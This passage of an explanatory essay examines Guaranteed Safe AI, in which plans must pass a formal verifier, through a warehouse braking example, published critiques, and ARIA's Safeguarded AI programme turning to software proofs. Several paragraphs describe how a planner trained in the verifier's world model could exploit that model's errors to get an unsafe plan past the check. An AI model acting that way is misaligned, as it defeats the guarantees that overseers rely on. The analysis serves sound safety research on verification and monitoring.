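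The feedback the planner gets on rejected plans also matters. A verifier can reject a plan without explanation, or it can return a counterexample, which is a trajectory in the model that violates the specification. Counterexamples help the planner remove real dangers, and they can't help it get a plan that is unsafe in the model past a sound verifier. There is therefore less reason to withhold counterexamples than the residuals from an invariant check. An engineer could give the planner the counterexamples and send the invariant alarms only to people.

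Even counterexamples can steer a planner toward the model's errors. Suppose the warehouse model underestimated the grip on concrete and overestimated it on paint. The counterexamples would all come from the concrete route, and the planner would learn to go through the loading bay.

The main weakness of these limits is that most of the optimization may happen before the planner's attempts are counted. GS AI places no restrictions on how developers produce the planner, so they may have already trained it over millions of runs in the same world model. Limiting such a planner to 20 attempts does little good if its first proposal already relies on grip that the loading bay has only in the model. A strict limit would have to cover training as well, which would make the planner less capable. The designers could instead train it in one model and verify its plans in another that different people had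 built from different data.

### Staying where the models are good

The remaining option is to use proofs only where the world model is very accurate. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that today's best theories of physics seem completely accurate in certain domains. For instance, the quantum effects of gravity appear irrelevant to present AI systems. The specification could require a system to stay within such a domain, and engineers could prove that a simpler world model covers everything the underlying laws allow. Dalrymple and colleagues expect this to take an immense amount of computation.

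Accurate laws also don't supply the facts about a particular floor. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a critique of the programme, argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, and that even with complete rules, collecting accurate enough data about the starting conditions would be very hard. In the warehouse, those conditions include the age of the paint and any dust or water on it.

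Biology is even harder. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a system that approves a genetic sequence only after verifying that its risk of harmful use is below a set limit. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* says proposals that depend on this kind of modelling require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He favours using AI to build verified software but doesn't consider it a substitute for AI safety work, partly because systems restricted in this way couldn't compete with generally capable AI.

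In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young argues that the obstacles are theoretical as well as practical. He reports ongoing work to prove that even simplified forms of an AI's verification of its own meaning are NP-complete, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly.

Critics also often note that no method can verify every possible program. In the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a supporter of the programme replies that designers don't need one, because they can build their systems to be easy to verify. This is a good answer for software and for the difficulty of finding proofs, but it helps less with the loading bay, where the proof was easy and the floor was not part of anyone's design. Another commenter, who strongly favours programs that carry their own proofs, still finds the proposals under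 discussion "wildly unrealistic."

Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complex to model. They say a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. An auditor could read "braking deceleration: 8 m/s² on all floors" and ask about the paint, but the same assumption might be invisible inside a neural network.

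They also argue that an AI could be a serious danger only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, in which case an accurate enough world model must be possible. This shows at most that the AI can predict the world well. Its knowledge may be in a form that no verifier can use, leaving the verifier with a cruder model that people can read. A planner that can predict the world better than the verifier's model is more dangerous than one that searches blindly for high scores, because it could recognize where the model is wrong and choose a plan that exploits the error. It would also need a goal that the unsafe plan serves, as the warehouse planner does if it gets credit only for speed.

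### The move toward software

The largest publicly funded test of these ideas has changed direction. ARIA began its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 to show that AI could work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a verifying "gatekeeper." Ammann, who has since succeeded Dalrymple as programme director, says timely international agreement on gatekeepers now looks less likely.

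In late 2025, ARIA cancelled an £18 million plan to fund a team that would train specialized AI for its Safeguarded AI programme, because it expected general AI models to gain many of the same abilities. It put the money into tools for building and checking formal models instead. ARIA also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and shifted the programme's main focus to cybersecurity. The programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, explains that AI had advanced faster than expected, which disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Existing projects on physical systems, such as one on pharmaceutical supply chains, will continue to their scheduled end.

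ARIA is now putting £22 million into eight projects that test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in real use, including code on millions of Android devices. A program is better suited to proof than a warehouse floor because its text determines much of what it will do. Ammann cites an earlier American programme in which verified components, such as the seL4 operating-system kernel, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real machines, including a manned helicopter.

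Proofs about software can also fail in practice because of model error. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by interfering with the physical properties of the hardware. The proofs about the programs were valid, but attackers looking for a way around them used chip behaviour that the world model had left out. ARIA's 2026 funding call included separate tracks for building verified components and for adversarial evaluation, so some teams could specialize in looking for such gaps.

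The programme's longer list of goals still includes physical systems. Ammann describes a main controller, a run-time monitor and a backup controller, with guarantees for all three working together. Ammann also describes plans for monitors that compare incoming observations with the mathematical model. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027, but ARIA still has a call for applications, which it reviews quarterly, and expects to fund a small number of projects through it.
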